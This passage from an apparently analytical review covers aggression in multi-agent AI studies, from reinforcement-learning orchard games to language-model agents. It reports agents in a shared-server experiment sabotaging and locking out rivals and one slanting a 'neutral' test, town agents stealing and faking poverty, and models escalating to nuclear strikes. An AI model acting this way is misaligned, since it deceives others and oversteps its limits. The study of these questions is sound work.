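Each run could end in extinction, victory for a single agent, or the survival of several. When Bertolotti and colleagues assigned the agents a mixture of seven strategies, the agents that survived longest on average were those that put half their capacity into polluting industry and half into weapons, and attacked weaker neighbours. "Killer" agents, which built as many weapons as possible and ignored warnings about the biosphere, came second. "Green" agents, which invested in sustainable industry and restored the biosphere, survived for the shortest time on average.

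But when every agent was green, several survived to the end in each of the 50 runs. Green agents could still attack if they were certain to win, but they built too few weapons to exhaust the biosphere or eliminate everyone else. The aggressive strategies thus did better than the green one in mixed populations, although all-green populations did far better than mixed ones. This resembles a social dilemma, but average survival time is a crude measure of success in a game that often ends with everyone extinct.

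In a further set of runs, the agents had no assigned strategy. Several agents survived to the end in 39 per cent of these runs, and all of them died out in the other 61 per cent. No agent eliminated all the others, so extinction did not require conquest, though the agents' weapons may have contributed to the extinctions by degrading the biosphere.

Foresight seems to have made the difference between survival and extinction. The agents' forecasts of the biosphere's condition looked an average of 7.2 turns ahead in the runs with survivors and 3.4 turns ahead in the runs that ended in extinction. Bertolotti and colleagues also attribute survival to fewer links between agents, and so fewer neighbours to fight, but agents averaged more links in the runs where several survived (3.6) than in those where all died (2.9). The forecast explanation fits better with the energy study, in which giving later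 rounds more weight was enough to save the reserve.

Hostility did not always make the ecological outcome worse. In one run with only killers and greens, the biosphere shrank steadily, but a single agent defeated all the others by the tenth turn, before the biosphere ran out. The winner's aggression had ended the other agents' demands on the resource.

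## When learned aggression protects the resource

Attacks can also reduce the strain on a shared resource when agents learn to fight by trial and error. Two 2017 experiments at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, began this line of research. Both used reinforcement learning and gave the agents no instructions about fighting.

### Two agents and a beam

In Gathering, two players collect apples and can knock each other out of the game with a beam. Leibo and colleagues varied how long an apple took to grow back and how long a player stayed out. They trained agents for 40 million steps under each combination and measured how often the agents fired the beam while both were in play.

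Agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarcer or removal lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. If the firing rate changed with further training, it almost always rose.

In Gathering, an attacker gains from a hit only by picking apples while its rival is away, so a hit is worth more when removal lasts longer. When apples grew back faster than one player could pick them, a rival's absence left nothing extra to collect, and agents did not learn to attack. Leibo and colleagues call the length of removal the "cost of conflict", but it falls on the player that gets hit. More harmful fights can reduce the share of hawks in Hawk–Dove because every hawk risks injury, whereas a more harmful hit in Gathering lets the attacker collect more apples.

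Patience made the agents more aggressive, because the benefit of a hit comes later. In the energy reserve, by contrast, greater patience had led selfish households to hold back. Larger neural networks also increased aggression in Gathering, since hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. A larger store of past experience reduced aggression, apparently because it improved agents' dodging more than their aim.

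Leibo and colleagues then matched the most aggressive policies against the least aggressive ones. When the payoffs formed a social dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two aggressive agents took turns knocking each other out, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one had none. Mutual aggression was therefore stable, even though it left both agents worse off than mutual peace. Aggression could not protect the apple supply either, because each apple grew back after a fixed delay no matter how heavily the agents harvested.

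### Twelve agents in an orchard

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a commons game in which apples regrow faster when more are left nearby. At each step, an empty spot has a 10 per cent chance of growing a new apple if there are more than four apples within two squares. The chance is 5 per cent with three or four apples, 1 per cent with one or two, and zero with none. As in the energy reserve, taking too much slows renewal, and a stripped patch stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. One hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps but doesn't directly change either agent's score.

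One agent's rewards reveal little about how the whole group is doing, so the researchers tracked four measures:

| Measure | What it records | Example with 12 agents and 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Apples collected by the whole group, per step | 2 if the group collects 2,000 apples |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality | 1 if all collect the same number, 0.08 if one agent collects everything |
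| Sustainability | Average step at which agents collect apples | About 500 if they harvest steadily, about 250 if they harvest steadily but strip the field by halfway |
| Peace | Average number of agents in play | 12 if nobody gets hit |

An agent alone in a small orchard learned to harvest sustainably. Twelve agents on a large open map went through three phases.

The agents started by wandering at random, which left plenty of apples to reseed the field, and their total harvest was close to the highest they ever achieved. Over roughly the first 900 episodes, they got better at finding dense patches. They also learned not to fire, because firing brought no benefit they could detect.

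By about episode 900, the agents had learned to pick apples so fast that the field was bare about 500 steps into an episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

The recovery began around episode 1,500, when agents learned that they could keep the last few apples for themselves by hitting a rival. As training continued, they attacked even when apples were more plentiful. Peace declined steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels.

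The attacks helped because an agent in time-out cannot harvest, so more apples survived to support regrowth. Each hit removes an agent for 25 steps, so keeping half of the twelve agents out at all times would take 240 hits per episode. No agent was rewarded for conserving the orchard. Each learned to fire because doing so brought it more apples, and the orchard recovered as a side effect.

Perolat and colleagues checked this explanation by training agents without the beam. Those agents often stripped the field before the episode ended, and their final sustainability score was considerably lower, so they had not learned restraint from more practice alone.

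Later papers give different explanations of the third phase. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) describes it as a period when agents adopt harvesting strategies that balance immediate reward against preserving the resource. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes the sustainability to agents excluding competitors, not to voluntary restraint. The run without the beam supports the second explanation, at least on the open map.

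The commons game is therefore a counterexample to the claim that hostility exhausts resources. The agents depleted the orchard after they learned not to fight, and it recovered when they started fighting. Hostility affects a resource by changing the total demand on it. Firing a beam uses no apples and removes a harvester, whereas the weapons in Bertolotti and colleagues' simulation wore down the biosphere even when nobody used them.

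Even so, the agents had an incentive to fight more than was good for the group. Perolat and colleagues compared groups with different mixes of policies that used the beam and policies that didn't. After 3,000 episodes of training, an agent earned more by using the beam no matter how many others did, so the equilibrium was for all twelve to use it. But the average return was highest when only five did. Once more than five agents were peaceful, each further agent that stopped attacking helped the remaining attackers and hurt the other peaceful agents, which had benefited from attacks on their competitors.

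Whether universal attack is a failure depends on the alternative. If the agents only gave up the beam, they would probably strip the field again. They would presumably do better than they do by fighting if they could agree to stop and to harvest less, but they had no means of negotiating.

### Holding a territory

On the open map, attacks protected the apples by temporarily removing competitors. Attacks can also protect a resource by keeping others out of a territory or by punishing those who take too much. These uses of force differ in who gets the resource and who bears the burden of protecting it.

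Perolat and colleagues studied exclusion by giving the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to control a small part of the map, drive others out and harvest sustainably there. The other eleven roamed more widely, generally depleted the area left to them, and each collected fewer apples.

The lone attacker did not need to care about the others to show restraint. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which presents a collection of test games for learning agents, explains the incentive. Until near the end of the episode, an agent with a patch to itself has no reason to take the last apple, because the patch would never grow back. If others can reach the patch, each has a reason to take the last apple before someone else does. An agent that keeps the others out no longer has that reason, and it faces the same problem as the agent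 that learned to harvest sustainably alone.

In one of the Melting Pot games, a single player can defend a room full of apples. In another version, defending a room takes two players, who must each trust the other to guard it and not to overharvest. Force can keep outsiders away there, but the partners still have to manage a commons.

Territory also changes how the harvest is divided. Perolat and colleagues tested this on four maps where all twelve agents could use the beam. On two maps, each walled region had a single entrance. Another map had regions with extra entrances, and the last had no interior walls. Outcomes were more unequal where regions were easier to defend. The first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the rewards for a long time.

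How long the advantage lasted depended on the map. When the single-entrance regions were equally productive, the early leader eventually lost its lead. When one region had denser apples, which grew back faster, the other agents never caught up. On the maps with extra entrances or no interior walls, learning first brought no lasting advantage. Agents held these territories by force, not through the respect for ownership that settles contests in Hawk–Dove, and much of the harm fell on the agents they shut out.

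### Punishing overuse

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses a different version of the orchard, in which a fine replaces the time-out. An attacker that hits its target loses 1 point, the value of one apple, and the target loses 50. The target stays in the game, so the fine can protect the apples only by changing how agents behave.

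Ordinary self-interested learners failed to sustain the orchard. Hughes and colleagues then gave some of the five agents an aversion to unequal rewards. In the basic form of their model, which comes from behavioural economics, an agent's utility is

own reward − (α/4) × (total by which others are ahead of it) − (β/4) × (total by which it is ahead of others).

The number α measures something like envy, and β something like guilt. The strongest results came from an α of 5 and a β of 0.05. With that α, a fine that cuts a rival's lead by 50 points reduces the envy of the agent that fired by 5 × 50/4 = 62.5 units, far more than the reward it loses by firing. The experiment smoothed rewards over time, so the amounts varied, but the incentive was the same.

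A single envious agent among the five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, even though it had no separate reward for conservation. Agents that harvested too fast got ahead of it, so it had the most reason to fine those depleting the orchard. The fines also took effect immediately, whereas the losses from depletion come much later, when a learner can hardly connect them to overharvesting. When the researchers delayed the envy signal, effective policing did not emerge.

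The method was very wasteful. Each successful fine destroyed 51 points, the value of 51 apples, and Hughes and colleagues report that "huge amounts of collective resource are lost to fines". Agents can therefore do poorly even when the orchard is sustained. Envy did not help in Cleanup, a companion game where apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from a water supply. Fines discouraged agents from taking too much, but agents didn't learn to clean from them.

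Punishment can help in other settings too. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) found that punishment raised cooperation among learning agents. Third-party punishment produced more cooperation than direct punishment, but direct punishment produced the highest total reward.

*Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (Gao and Ventresca, April 2026) examined which agents in a social network do the punishing. It used the orchard with the same fines. Each agent's reward included the rewards of certain agents connected to it. In one set of runs, these were all its direct neighbours, so the agent with the most connections had the most other agents' rewards counted in its own.

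In most of the five-agent networks, a best-connected agent became one of the two most aggressive and collected the fewest apples. In the wheel network, where one hub is linked to four agents in a ring, the hub's firing measure rose from 1.2 early in training to 46, then settled at 17, while the other four agents ended between 3 and 13. Gao and Ventresca interpret the hub's aggression as a cooperative policy because it punished agents that depleted the apples and so protected the group the hub cared about.

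The hub gave up apples of its own to do this, so its aggression looks individually self-defeating if judged by its own harvest. But the sacrifice could be worthwhile by the hub's aims, which also included its neighbours' rewards.

Other agents could benefit from the protection without sharing the burden of providing it. In some runs, agents cared only about neighbours who belonged to the same tightly connected group of three. In one five-agent network, one member of such a group typically fired about three times as often as its two partners, to its own disadvantage. The two agents outside the group fired even more than its members and collected more apples, which Gao and Ventresca attribute to selfish exploitation. An agent that fired often could therefore be either punishing others or acting selfishly.

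The evidence that the punishment was selective is indirect. Gao and Ventresca list measures such as how often each agent fired and how many apples it collected, but not whom it hit. Their interpretation fits the pattern of rewards, though a record of targets would test it better.

The protective policy was also hard to learn. In the star network, where four agents are linked only to a central one, the central agent learned to punish in two of five runs. In the other three, it fired less than any other agent, while the outer agents fired indiscriminately and competed for immediate rewards. Those runs had the lowest collective return of any network.

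### Permanent removal and lasting damage

A time-out lasts 25 steps, or 2.5 per cent of an episode. When everyone attacks, the agents can take turns being absent, and each benefits while others are out. If a hit removed an agent for the whole episode, six hits at the start would remove as much harvesting time as 240 temporary ones. The apples might well survive, since Perolat and colleagues designed their large map so that a single agent could not strip it. But the six removed agents would get nothing, and if the fighting continued, too few harvesters might remain to use what grew.

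In Melting Pot's Territory games, players can also damage the resource itself. Players claim blocks of wall, which start paying their owner after 100 steps. A hit removes a player for the rest of the episode and frees everything that player had claimed. Two hits on a block destroy it permanently. A block claimed at the start pays out about 9 times on average over the remaining 900 steps, so destroying it early deprives every player of that income.

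Peaceful use doesn't wear these blocks down, so removing a player cannot help the blocks recover. In the version where players start in separate rooms, the designers warn that an invasion could cause "deadweight loss on everyone". A player that invades a neighbour leaves its own room undefended, which gives others a reason to invade that room. This argument is based on the rules rather than on measured results. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) kept permanent removal and permanent destruction, but required two hits to remove a player.

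Killing need not destroy resources, however. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated evolving populations in which an attack kills any agent in a small area in front of the attacker. A dead agent's remaining supplies return to the ground, where others can eat them. Agents that could see attacked fairly rarely, but about 75 per cent of their attacks succeeded, and their populations were larger and more stable than those of blind agents. The sighted agents were also better at finding food, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of aggression. The simulations do show that a large population can persist even when its members can kill one another.

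*Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (Zandee, Waring and Ringsmuth, 2026) tests the link between lethal conflict and conservation more directly. Its simulated agents inherit strategies, with occasional mutations, and sometimes copy heavier neighbours, but they don't plan or learn by reinforcement. Some never harvest more than the maximum sustainable yield, while others take as much as they can. Each agent also carries a group marker and follows one of three rules for fighting: attack nobody, attack only neighbours from other groups, or attack every neighbour. Both sides use energy in a fight, and the loser also loses body mass and may die. The winner can then take over the loser's patch or place offspring there.

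When each patch had its own renewable resource, 98 per cent of runs lasted the full 1,000 steps, though many agents died. The population's total mass peaked at about step 25 and had fallen to 40 per cent of that peak by step 100. Agents that stripped their surroundings, or failed to keep overusers out, died when their local resource ran out, and the restrained harvesters slowly spread into the empty land as it recovered.

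Agents that attacked every neighbour soon died out, because fighting killed them directly and used energy they needed for growth and reproduction. Attacking only outsiders became the most common rule. Restrained harvesters still did worse than greedy members of their own groups, but groups with more restraint did better than groups with less. In these runs, that advantage was large enough for restraint to spread.

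Zandee and colleagues then replaced the local resources with one pool open to all and left the fighting rules unchanged. In every run, both the resource and the population collapsed, after 123 steps on average. A group could still kill intruders at its border, but it could not stop the survivors on the other side from drawing on the same pool.

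## Sabotage and escalation between language-model agents

The agents that fought in the orchard learned to attack over thousands of episodes because attacking brought them more apples. Agents built on language models can begin fighting within hours of starting work, without such training, and often explain why in their written reasoning.

A conflict escalates when each hostile act gives the other side a stronger reason for the next. An agent that suffers a small attack has a loss to recover and now expects further attacks, so it responds with a larger one. The first attacker then has the same two reasons to attack harder still. Two Tit for Tat players that trade defections after one defects by accident are not escalating, because each defection only repeats the last.

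Such a conflict can start without any hostility. Suppose an agent believes there is a 10 per cent chance that another agent is hostile, and then finds that the other has overwritten its work. It assumes that a hostile agent would do this 90 per cent of the time, and a harmless one only 2 per cent of the time, by accident. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the chance of hostility is now

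(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.83.

But the other agent may have instructions to put something else in the same place. In that case, a harmless agent would also overwrite the work 90 per cent of the time, and the chance of hostility stays at 10 per cent. The first calculation omits this explanation, so ordinary interference looks like an attack. If the agent retaliates by disabling the other's program, it gives the other good evidence of a deliberate attack and makes a harmless agent hostile.

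### Three agents and one server

Anthropic put agents in almost exactly this position after seeing similar behaviour in real deployments. In each run, three copies of one Claude model shared a server running a Python program. Each copy had instructions to move the program to a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript), and none knew at first that the others existed. The instructions conflicted, so at most one agent could succeed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs for each model.

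With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They shut down one another's programs, disguised their own work and tried to keep their rivals off the server. Their methods grew more aggressive as the conflict continued.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended, though some never settled. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all the agents agreed on a resolution.

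With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, with dozens still unresolved when time ran out. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled most of their runs within two hours.

The figure for Mythos 5 describes only how the fights ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the related Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, then restored the others' access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that the Mythos models often locked rivals out before resolving a conflict productively, and that more capable models can take forceful action faster.

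An agent can understand its rivals correctly and still see force as the quickest way to restore order. In one run, Mythos Preview considered revoking the other agents' access while recognising that this might harm "real colleagues". It weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the server unusable.

The endings rank differently if one counts only how many of the three assigned tasks each could complete:

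| Ending | What happened | Assigned tasks it could complete |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out | 1 |
| Passivity | All but one agent gave up | 1 |
| Truce with a contest | The agents let a test choose the language | 1 |
| Truce by standing down | All agents stopped, often to ask for a human | 0, until a human decided |
| No settlement | The fight outlasted the four hours | 0 |

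If finishing the task was all that mattered, a lockout was a success for the agent that achieved it, and its aggression was not self-defeating. An endless fight was the worst result for everyone, because no agent finished and the fighting harmed the server.

A calculation shows why agents might keep fighting anyway. Suppose that three evenly matched agents fight, and that 60 per cent of such fights end with one of them in control. Each agent then has a 20 per cent chance of finishing its task. If they drew lots and the losers withdrew, each would have a 33 per cent chance, so fighting is collectively self-defeating. But an agent that withdraws while the other two fight on has no chance, so it loses by stopping alone unless nobody can win the fight.

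In several runs, Mythos 5 agents tested how well the program performed in each language instead of drawing lots, and the losers conceded the server to the winner. This was less fair than a lottery. In one run, the agent assigned to Rust suggested the test because Rust would probably win, and looked for measures that would favour Rust while appearing neutral. In its reasoning, it called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". The agents assigned to Go and TypeScript honoured the result, although they might still have had some chance of completing their own tasks if they had returned to sabotage.

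Whether the losers failed their users depends on how we read their instructions. Anthropic points out that a request to buy shoes carries unstated limits, such as a size and a budget. Someone who asks for a program in Go presumably doesn't want an agent to wreck two colleagues' work to write it. An agent that stops and asks a human respects those limits, though it leaves its task unfinished. But if an agent gives up the server after a contest its user never heard about, it may be respecting the other agents' interests more than its user's.

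Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 behaved worst, which Anthropic attributes to their repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do. In many of the runs that ended in truces, agents realised that their rivals had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They removed their sabotage, left written apologies and asked for a human. This fits the account of mistaken attribution, but the agents' tasks were also incompatible, and would have remained so without the mistake. Rerunning the experiment with agents that knew one another's tasks from the start would show how much of the fighting the mistake caused.

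### Ten agents in a simulated town

Agents can also fight when their assignments don't require anyone to lose. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of a simulated town, each with ten agents that lived there for up to 15 days. Four of the towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth used a mix of those four models. Every town had the same starting conditions and the same set of roles, such as explorer and resource strategist.

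Each agent lost energy constantly and died if it ran out. Agents spent credits to recharge, and earned them by presenting their achievements to the others for a vote. They could also give credits away, steal up to 10 at a time, punch one another or set fire to buildings. The town's rules prohibited theft, violence and arson. Agents could talk freely, and could change the rules or permanently remove an agent with a 70 per cent vote.

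Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the announcement by the company that ran the study, gives the number of crimes in one representative run of each town:

| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 in about four days | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |

Crime rates were a poor predictor of survival. The Gemini agents committed about 46 crimes a day for 15 days, and all survived. The Grok agents committed crimes at about the same rate, and all were dead after four days. The GPT-5-mini agents were almost entirely peaceful but died within a week because they neglected to do what they needed to survive. The Gemini result shows that a population can survive frequent crime, and these totals don't show that aggression destroyed the Grok town. Theft could still have contributed to the deaths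 there, since a robbed agent may be unable to recharge.

The log of the Grok town contains a clear case of escalation. On the first day, an agent named Blackbox punched another, Anchor, which hit back in the same minute. About an hour later, a third agent, Flora, threatened Anchor and then stole its credits. Anchor demanded double the amount back and threatened to put a bounty on Flora. By the end of the day, five of the ten agents had broken the rules.

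In the mixed town, retaliation didn't stop the attacks. Flora, which ran on Gemini there, burned three buildings on day 4. It also twice burned the home of Kade, an agent that ran on Claude, and on day 10 Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. Kade didn't escalate further. These three acts were its only violations in 4,122 actions, and it had broken no rules in the Claude-only town. Flora burned 12 buildings on day 12.

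Akkil and colleagues use Kade's behaviour as an example of "normative drift", in which an agent's conduct depends partly on the agents around it. The Grok agents changed far more, and in the opposite direction. Violations made up 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town but only 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. This could mean that calmer neighbours restrained them. However, Grok filled only three of the ten roles in the mixed town, so the two rates also cover different sets of roles.

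An agent's underlying model did not determine its behaviour either. In a breakdown of 237 violations in the mixed town, two Gemini agents committed 216 and the third committed three. This breakdown is hard to reconcile with the 352 crimes in the company's announcement, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the broad contrasts.

The agents' prompts gave them reasons to fight, although Desmarais describes them as left to their own devices in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, a report for Euronews. Every agent had a need called "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to satisfy it, while adding that violence was a crime. One agent's role was to manufacture conflict, including through physical confrontations. The study therefore shows how models responded to a mixture of prohibition and encouragement, but it is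 weaker evidence of what they would do without either.

A count of punches, thefts and fires also leaves out aggression through speech. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' pleas for help against the record of who held credits. In the Claude town, they confirmed 18 false claims of poverty, in which an agent with unspent credits told others it had none and would shut down without a donation. The mixed town had seven, the Grok town four and the Gemini town three. An agent that takes credits by deceit lowers another's payoff for its own gain, so the Claude town had some aggression even though it had no recorded crimes.

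Each town of ten agents is closer to a single observation than to ten independent tests of a model, because the agents react to one another and one early fight can draw in half the population. Emergence AI ran every configuration several times and reports that the general pattern held, although the numbers varied. The models were also cheaper variants, not their makers' best. The study shows that identical rules can produce peace, lasting disorder or extinction, but it can't establish that one company's models are generally more violent than another's.

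### When sabotage costs a turn

Agents in a second survival economy almost never attacked. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) gave five small open-weight models a limited supply of energy, which they used up with every word they generated. In each of 30 rounds, an agent could earn 200, 500 or 800 units by answering an exam question, depending on its difficulty. An agent with no energy left shut down unless another donated some. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own energy in one setting and the group's total in another.

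Hansen and colleagues then added a sabotage option. For 10 units, an agent could cancel every agent's reward for one of the 12 questions. Across five runs in each setting, only one agent used this option. It did so four times, always when the agents were competing.

The fee was small, but sabotage also used up the agent's action for the round, so it could not earn anything. The agent could not see which questions its rivals would choose. If four rivals picked at random from 12 questions, a saboteur would hit one of them about once in three attempts, and a hit would add nothing to its own energy. Sabotage was therefore closer to spite than to aggression for an agent that wanted only to maximise its own supply, and such an agent could decline it without any goodwill towards its rivals.

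The only model that chose sabotage may also have had less to lose than the others. In the version without sabotage, it earned only 0.55 units for every unit it spent, and sitting out a round cost 10 units, the same as sabotage.

Agents hindered rivals more often through recommendations than through sabotage. Before each round, they recommended actions to one another. Agents who answered the same question correctly split the reward, so an agent could reduce its rivals' earnings by steering them all to one question and choosing a different one itself. Agents recommended the same question to others more often when they were competing than when they shared a goal. Hansen and colleagues caution that these recommendations are not always irrational or self-serving. Still, the contrast with sabotage suggests that agents are more likely to hinder rivals when they give up little by doing so, since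 they had to write recommendations anyway.

These results come from five runs per setting with models of only 4 to 9 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence that language models in general avoid sabotage. But they do show that competition for survival is not enough to produce sabotage when the attacker gains nothing from a rival's loss.

### Nuclear crises with one winner

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated crises in which a rival's loss was always the attacker's gain. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides declared an intention and chose an action at the same time, and the two did not have to match. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

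Payne assigned every option a number that the models could not see, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for nuclear war. The side that chose the higher number generally gained territory, and it gained more when the gap was larger. A side won outright when its lead reached 5 points. Otherwise, the side with more territory when time ran out won.

If escalation worked by frightening the other side, opponents should have backed down after a serious threat or attack. They seldom did:

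| Move by one side | Cases | Opponent then de-escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear step, from an alert upwards | 268 | 25% |
| Explicit threat to respond if the opponent did something | 285 | 27% |
| Action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike | 28 | 14% |

The last figure is 18 per cent in Payne's main text, but by either number, nuclear attacks appear to have won few concessions. Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

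Payne concludes that crossing a nuclear threshold usually provoked counter-escalation. The evidence more directly supports the claim that opponents did not retreat, because the cases without a retreat include some in which the opponent held steady. The percentages would also be easier to interpret with a baseline, such as how often a side de-escalated after its opponent made a mild move.

Escalation nevertheless won matches. In matches without a deadline, Claude won all six it played against the other models, usually by escalating faster than they did, while GPT-5.2 showed restraint and lost all four it played. Its opponents came to trust that restraint and escalated because they expected no serious response. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive and won six of eight matches.

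These victories came from the scoring rule. The more aggressive side took territory whether or not its opponent was intimidated, so a side could win by escalating without gaining any concessions. When both sides used limited nuclear strikes, each lost roughly 23 per cent of its conventional strength per turn. A real government would also consider the deaths, but the final result in these games depended only on which side led in territory, so escalation could hardly be collectively self-defeating.

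The scenarios gave further reasons not to back down. According to one, a state that showed any weakness would lose its allies, and according to another, whichever side struck first would probably survive. Deadlines also removed the later turns in which an opponent could retaliate, much as a known last round does in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two games ended with nuclear strikes on the final turn. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, so the deadline may not explain the whole change in GPT-5.2's behaviour.

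The games gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more severe. Only the side responsible knew it was an accident, so its opponent could mistake it for a deliberate choice. Such accidents happened in 86 per cent of games. A side could have explained the accident in a public statement, but it could also benefit from the misunderstanding. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably, and that this gave it an opportunity. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear attacks happened when accidents escalated deliberate choices that were already extreme.

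Recognising the danger of escalation did not always prevent it. In one game against Gemini, Claude noted that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. In a game between two copies of Claude, one described the situation as an extremely dangerous spiral and then chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes. It reasoned that backing down would show every rival that pressure worked. A better understanding of its opponent would not have removed this concern about reputation.

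### What differed between the studies

Sabotage was common in some of the four studies and rare in others. Differences in their rules may explain this, but the studies also used different models, so comparing them cannot isolate a single cause.

| Study | Could every agent succeed? | What an attack cost the attacker | Communication | Could agents call a human? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | no | time, and the risk of retaliation | written messages, once they discovered one another | yes |
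| Akkil and colleagues | yes, though credits were scarce | the risk of retaliation, damaged relationships or removal by vote | free conversation and public votes | no |
| Hansen and colleagues | yes | 10 units and the chance to earn that round | recommendations before each round | no |
| Payne | no | damage to its own forces | declared intentions, which could be false | no |

Incompatible goals made attacks more rewarding. In Anthropic's experiment and in Payne's games, an agent could finish first only by stopping its rival from doing so, whereas in the Energy Society an agent could do well while ignoring everyone else. Even with incompatible goals, nearly all the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. Although agents in the Gemini and Grok towns had compatible goals, those towns were not peaceful.

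The payoff from an attack helps explain the difference between the two survival economies. In the simulated town, an agent could gain up to 10 credits by stealing, more than three times its starting balance. In the Energy Society, sabotage gained the saboteur nothing and used up a turn. Agents might have used sabotage far more often if it had transferred the cancelled reward to the saboteur. Hansen and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to make attacks unprofitable, but it does not show that agents will refrain from profitable ones.

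Communication helped when agents had misunderstood each other. Anthropic's agents could explain that they were following conflicting instructions, which gave their rivals an innocent explanation for the damage. The agents in the Grok town could talk freely, but much of their talk was threats. In Payne's games, a peaceful declaration carried little information, because an agent planning an attack could make the same one. When escalating to nuclear levels, Claude usually went further than it had announced.

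The agents in Anthropic's experiment could also ask a human to decide, which agents in the other studies could not. This let an agent stop fighting without conceding to its rival or trusting it to judge fairly. The option probably made truces easier, especially when both agents could see that their instructions conflicted. But the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, had the same option, and most of their runs still ended by force or not at all.

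## Conditions under which aggression pays and lasts

Aggression is most rewarding when a single win can settle the contest permanently, as when an agent locked its rivals out of Anthropic's shared server. Aggressors also do better when they can use what they win in the next fight, when their reward depends on finishing ahead of others instead of on how much they earn, and when other agents copy whoever earned most. In Hawk–Dove, universal aggression is stable when losing a fight does less harm than the prize is worth, but these conditions can sustain aggression even when losing does more harm than that.

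### When a small lead decides the fight

In Hawk–Dove, two hawks always have equal chances. In most real contests, the side that puts more into a fight is likelier to win, and a great deal depends on how much likelier. The economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed this with a contest function, a formula that turns each side's fighting effort into its share of whatever they are fighting over. If the efforts are *F*₁ and *F*₂ and the shares are *p*₁ and *p*₂, then

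*p*₁/*p*₂ = (*F*₁/*F*₂)^*m*.

The exponent *m* measures how decisive greater effort is. A side that puts in twice its rival's effort gets two thirds of the total if *m* is 1 and eight ninths if *m* is 3. In contests with a single winner, *p* is each side's chance of winning.

Suppose two rivals repeatedly fight over everything they own. Each puts the same fraction of its holdings into every fight, and one starts with twice as much as the other. The table shows the stronger side's share of the total.

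| Exponent *m* | At the start | After one fight | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 59% | 54% | 52% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 89% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |

A balance between armed rivals holds when *m* is below 1, because each fight shrinks the lead. If *m* is above 1, each fight enlarges the lead until one side has practically everything.

A stable balance can still be very unequal. If one side puts twice as large a fraction of its holdings into fighting as the other, the ratio between their holdings settles at 2^(*m*/(1 − *m*)). This ratio is 2 to 1 when *m* is 0.5, 8 to 1 when it is 0.75, and 512 to 1 when it is 0.9. A rival left with so little may be unable to continue, in which case the balance collapses even though *m* is below 1.

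An armed balance lasts even though both agents would do better if neither armed. Suppose that two equal agents compete once for a prize worth 4, and that the exponent *m* is 1. If one spends 1 on fighting, the other also does best by spending 1, so each ends up with an average of 1. They would have averaged 2 if neither had spent anything. But an agent that spent nothing while its rival spent 1 would get nothing, so neither gains by disarming alone. The waste grows with *m*, because in equilibrium each agent spends *m*/4 of the prize's value. When *m* is 2, the two of them use up the whole prize.

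Aggression can pay and last when one agent wins outright, because the winner keeps the gains and nobody is left to challenge it. On Anthropic's server, an agent could win outright by revoking the others' access moments before they revoked its own. In Gathering, no victory was final because players that were hit later returned to the game.

On a shared server, an administrator account that the agents can't access would remove this condition, because it could be used to let the losers back in. Quick backups would have a similar effect. Both measures reduce what an agent gains by being slightly faster or stronger, though they don't prevent attacks. They might also replace a quick victory with an endless fight, which was the worst result for everyone in the server experiment.

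### When winnings pay for the next fight

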